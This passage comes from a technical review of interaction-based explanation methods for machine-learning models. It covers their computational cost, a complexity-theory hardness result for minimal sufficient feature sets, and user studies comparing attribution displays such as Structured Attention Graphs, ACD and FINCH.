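| ResNet | 0.19 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| DenseNet | 0.25 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| MobileNet | 0.09 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 46.5 |

On VGG, Archipelago takes about 70 times as long as Integrated Gradients, and H-Sets takes about 180 times as long. A doctor who needs an explanation of one scan can reasonably wait 24 seconds for H-Sets. For 1,000 images, H-Sets takes about six and a half hours, while Integrated Gradients takes about two minutes.

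Integrated Gradients runs fastest on MobileNet, a small network designed for speed, but the two methods that use second derivatives, CASO and H-Sets, run slowest on it. Explanations of a fast network therefore aren't necessarily quick to compute. Mehrotra and colleagues say that smaller sets or a higher interaction threshold would substantially reduce the running time of H-Sets with little effect on its deletion scores. They accept the extra time in exchange for more faithful explanations, but on the bird photographs, Integrated Gradients was nearly as faithful as H-Sets and took a fraction of a second.

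### A hardness theorem

All of these methods estimate scores or fit approximations. Finding the smallest set of features that provably guarantees a prediction is much harder, and Refaeli and colleagues prove that interactions are part of the reason.

They measure the cost in verification queries. Each query runs a verifier, a program that checks whether a network gives the same label to every input in a given range. Answering even one query is NP-hard, though current verifiers often succeed in practice.

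For an additive model, each feature's worst effect on the score can be measured separately, so the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of features. The features that lower the score least are then left free, as many as possible without letting the score reach the decision threshold, and the rest are fixed. Suppose the score is 1.0 above the threshold, and four features can lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three can lower it by only 0.9 together, so fixing the fourth is enough to keep the label.

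This method fails when features interact. If two features can substitute for each other, freeing either one alone does not change the label, but freeing both may. Scores for individual features cannot capture this, so one has to consider sets of features.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is then $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, even if no term of the model involves more than some constant number of features. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of at most $B$ features to fix, and the responses are the values the other features could take. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, solving such a problem takes exponentially many verification queries in the worst case. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't establish that the problem is this hard for models with only pairwise terms.

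Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even with a perfect list of interactions. The theorem establishes this difficulty for models that are sums of explicit terms, whose interactions are known from the start.

The theorem doesn't apply to approximate scores, including those of SPEX, ProxySPEX and the Sobol indices, which come with no guarantee over all possible inputs. It also doesn't apply to sets that are only subset-minimal, since dropping features one at a time takes only one query per feature. The two workarounds that Refaeli and colleagues propose also avoid the worst case. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, for which the main calculation goes through every subset of each term's features. A pair has 4 subsets and a term of order four has 16, so the work grows quickly with the order but only in proportion to the number of terms.

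For an ordinary neural network, finding the smallest sufficient set of regions was already known to be $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Giving the regions additive scores doesn't change that, because the difficulty comes from the network itself. The theorem therefore supports building additive models when provable explanations matter, but it doesn't justify preferring additive explanations for a model that has interactions.

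## Whether people can use explanations with interactions

An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately and still confuse its readers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that a better explanation helps people only if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and that accuracy improves their understanding. Measures such as $R^2$ test only the first condition.

Suppose a reader has to guess the classifier's score for the kettle sentence with "never" masked and "fails" visible. The correct answer is 0.1, which is clearly negative. With Shapley values, the reader would start from 0.5 (the score with both words masked), add 0.05 for "fails" and guess 0.55. With separate interaction terms, the reader would start from the same 0.5, add −0.4 for "fails", leave out the pair term and get 0.1. Total-order indices of 0.99 and 0.63 show that both words matter, but give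 no way to calculate an output. With a score of +0.4 for the group "never fails", the reader could predict only what happens when both words are masked.

Interaction terms do best here, but an explanation of two words has only three terms. For one patient in Xu and colleagues' Covid-19 example, n-Shapley values produce 2,516 terms. One assigns +7.8 percentage points to age and hypertension together, and another assigns −9.0 to the same two features combined with diabetes and race. Defenders of additive scores can reply that nobody will read such a list correctly, so a rough explanation that people can use is better. Only experiments with people can settle this, and few have compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

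### Additive scores are not always easy to read

The case for additive scores assumes that people understand them, which is only partly true. The survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a study by Meza Martínez and colleagues in which non-experts used SHAP on German credit data. The participants found SHAP hard to understand, mainly because of how it handles probabilities, but informative once they understood it.

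*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested LIME and SHAP with users. People understood SHAP significantly less well for cases close to the decision boundary. Seeing explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples helped them predict the model's output, especially with LIME. Adding a few such examples may therefore help readers without changing the scores.

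In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), people judged whether a model's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. The results suggest that the explanations alone may not be very useful for this task.

These studies weaken the claim that additive scores are easy to use, but they don't show that interaction terms would be easier. Someone who struggles to interpret a change in probability for one feature will probably also struggle to interpret a surplus for two.

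### Predicting how a model responds to masking

The most direct evidence comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), a preprint by Vivswan Shitole and colleagues that describes Structured Attention Graphs. Each graph starts from up to three small sets of patches, each enough to keep the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original value. Below each set, the graph shows the smaller sets left after removing one patch, with the classifier's confidence for each. It continues this way until confidence falls below 40%.

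The researchers recruited 60 engineering students and randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw these graphs, one saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, and one saw heatmaps from I-GOS, which optimises a mask over the image. Each student answered questions about ten ImageNet photographs. Each question showed two partly masked versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students answered first without an explanation and then with one.

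| Explanation | Average correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured Attention Graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give 5. Students did better with graphs than with either heatmap, and both differences were statistically significant. Students who used graphs were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while those who used heatmaps were about equally confident in both. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account by the same group, reports average accuracy of 57% without an explanation and 86% with a graph. Students did slightly worse with either heatmap than with no explanation, though not significantly. The graphs took longer to read.

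This experiment measures how well students predict the model's behaviour, not which explanation they prefer, and the difference is large. But interactions may be only part of the reason for that difference. The graph shows the network's actual confidence for several masked images, and the questions are about other masked images of the same photograph. Students could also click on an option to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. They may have done well partly by finding a similar case. A heatmap doesn't show the network's output for any masked image, so a fairer control would give readers the same masked images with confidences predicted by an additive fit.

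A follow-up with 40 more students tested two reduced versions. One group saw the graph but could not click on it, and the other could click on the top sets but did not see the rest of the graph. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version. Students who saw the graph without clicking still scored higher than those who saw either heatmap, so clicking does not explain the whole advantage. The second group's lower score suggests that a list of sufficient sets alone is less useful than one that also shows what happens when a patch is missing.

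The choice of photographs also matters. According to the later account, the task used images with multiple explanations, where a single heatmap is most likely to mislead. It is unclear how common such images are. The preprint reports that its widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sufficient sets per image, but another of its tables shows only one such set for 79% of images. These figures are hard to reconcile, and if the second is right, the graph would have less of an advantage on most photographs.

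### Choosing a model and ranking explanations

Chandan Singh, W. James Murdoch and Bin Yu tested a different display in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018). Their method, ACD, scores single words or small image regions, then merges them into larger groups and scores those too. This produces a tree with the whole input at the top.

Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class compared ACD with three methods that don't build a tree: Integrated Gradients, occlusion and contextual decomposition (CD). ACD uses CD's scores, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the benefit of the tree. In the first task, students saw explanations of two predictions from each of two networks and had to pick the more accurate network. The weaker network was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled. Each student made three choices for every method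 and data set, or 36 in total.

On film-review sentences, students did better than chance with ACD and CD. ACD was significantly better than Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than CD. On handwritten digits, all four methods gave similar results. On ImageNet, only ACD beat chance, but its leads over the other methods were not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). With 33 choices per method on each data set, the study was too small to establish any but large differences.

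In the second task, the students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much trust they inspired. ACD averaged 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was the best rank, and it ranked significantly higher than every other method on both ImageNet and film reviews. But all the predictions in this task were correct, so it doesn't show whether ACD would help people distrust a wrong one. This is a concern because in several studies cited in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, explanations made people rely more on a model whether or not it was right.

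Students did not have to predict an output in either task. Picking the better network requires some understanding of the models, but a student could do it by noticing which explanation looked more sensible. The trust ranking measures only students' opinions.

*CafGa* (2025), a study of grouped text, also relies on opinion. It presents a tool with which people create customised attributions for language models. In the second stage of its evaluation, experts chose the most helpful explanation in each of ten sets. Each set contained one explanation made by a person with the tool and two made by automatic methods. The experts' choices show which explanations they preferred, but not whether those explanations gave them a correct picture of the model.

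### Tests that replace the reader

Two of the group methods are said to produce more interpretable explanations, but people didn't read the explanations in the main experiments. Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago against existing human labels, partly because they didn't want an explanation to make a working model look faulty.

The same experiment shows how easily people could misread a pair term. The correlation with people's ratings of phrases was 0.84 for Archipelago, but only 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The raters judged whole phrases, while a pair term leaves out the words' separate effects, so the low correlations don't mean the two indices are wrong. But a reader who takes the positive term for "bad" and "awful" as praise would misunderstand the model.

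Xu and colleagues come closer to a prediction test. They adapt a design by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people see several explanations and then predict the model's output on new data, but they replace the people with a calculation that adds up the scores in each explanation. iSHAP's $R^2$ of 0.9 on credit data therefore reflects a reader who never forgets a term or makes an arithmetic error. Real readers would probably lose more accuracy on a long list of scores than on a short one, which would favour iSHAP over n-Shapley values but could also favour SHAP over iSHAP.

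### What the displays leave out

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that "manually parsing interactions can be slow" and that the most useful display differs between text and images. They call for better visualisation and ways to simplify the interactions after SPEX finds them.

A network draws each feature as a point and each interacting pair as a line. Xu and colleagues use one to supplement iSHAP's group scores. It shows clearly which pairs interact, but it can't distinguish one joint effect of three features from three separate pairwise effects. For example, in both $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, every pair has a nonzero average second difference, so both would appear as a triangle.

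For text, Archipelago colours words by their group's score and draws arrows between those that interact. In one film review, the arrows connect part of "lousy" with the "un" of a much later word. Arrows work well over such distances, but they don't show whether two words reinforce or replace each other. The colour doesn't either, because it shows only the group's total effect.

ACD's tree handles this better. In one review, the network gives a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary. The error appears only where the two phrases merge and their combined score becomes positive. The reader can see where the prediction goes wrong, but has to compare three scores to work out the size of the interaction. A tree also places each word in only one branch at a time, so it can't show two overlapping interactions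 side by side.

For the photograph of the dog with a basketball, Kang and colleagues use one map for positive interactions and another for negative ones, which prevents synergy and redundancy from cancelling out. But a patch of the dog can belong in both maps, because it reinforces the ball and duplicates the rest of the dog. Colouring the patches would not show which partner is responsible for which effect, so the maps also have to mark the pairs.

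*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) uses curves instead, for tabular data. The tool might first plot predicted bicycle rentals against the hour of the day, then redraw the curve for weekends, and again for weekends in winter. Each step uses only data points similar to the case being explained. An optional dotted line shows where the curve would be if the added feature had only a main effect, and the gap between this line and the actual curve is the interaction.

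Five machine-learning experts tested FINCH after a guided tutorial. They rated its usability at 82 out of 100 and agreed that it helped them understand the model. But all five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Kleinau and colleagues conclude that this view may need significant reworking or a longer tutorial. The study had no comparison group and relied mainly on ratings and comments, so it doesn't show whether FINCH improves on SHAP. But it suggests that even experts find the distinction between main effects and interactions hard to read from a chart.

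Part of the difficulty may be that correlations can look like interactions in the chart, because FINCH selects real data points instead of changing features independently. In the exam example, the score is additive, but students who do the homework have usually studied as well, so the gap between the lines would show an interaction of −2 that the scoring rule doesn't contain.

### Labels instead of more numbers

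Oh's case-based taxonomy of August 2026 instead describes each feature's behaviour with a single word. It compares the feature's standalone effect, measured by adding it to a background example, with its effect in context, measured by removing it from the actual input. The difference is the interaction effect.

A feature is *inactive* if both effects are negligible and *standalone* if they are about equal. It is *reversed* if they have opposite signs and *amplified* if the context makes the effect larger. If the context makes the effect smaller, the feature is *redundant* when the other features can supply at least half of the lost effect, and *gated* when they can't. For example, one condition of an AND is gated when the other condition is false.

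With a single fixed baseline, the labels distinguish several functions that Shapley values don't.

| Value function | Shapley value of each region | Standalone effect | Effect in context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Standalone |
| AND of two | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Amplified |
| OR of two | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | Redundant |
| XOR of two | 0 | 1 | −1 | Reversed |
| AND of three | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | Amplified |
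| Majority of three | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Inactive |

In the kettle sentence, "fails" has a standalone effect of −0.4 and an effect in context of +0.5, so it is labelled "reversed". This label is much more informative than the word's Shapley value of 0.05. "Never" has effects of −0.1 and +0.8, so it is also labelled "reversed" if the analyst counts an effect of 0.1 as relevant, but "amplified" if the threshold is 0.2. Oh treats this threshold as a matter of interpretation, and reports how often a word gets the same label when the background examples are resampled.

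Oh's labels are meant to make interactions easier to interpret, and Oh doesn't claim to find interactions more accurately than existing indices. On fitted models, the labels matched the known logic in 95% of cases. This result measures the labels' accuracy, but it doesn't show whether people who see "redundant" or "gated" predict the model's behavior better than people who see SHAP values. The six labels could suit an experiment on that question well, because they add only one word per feature.

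A label doesn't identify which other feature a feature interacts with, so Oh adds a second step that measures interactions between pairs of the 12 features that interact most strongly. The last row of the table shows a more serious limitation. In the majority function, adding one region to a fully masked input doesn't change the output, and neither does removing one from the intact input. All three regions are therefore labeled "inactive", although any two of them determine the output. A photograph could easily produce the same result, since the network can rarely recognize an object from one small patch and can often recognize it with that patch missing.
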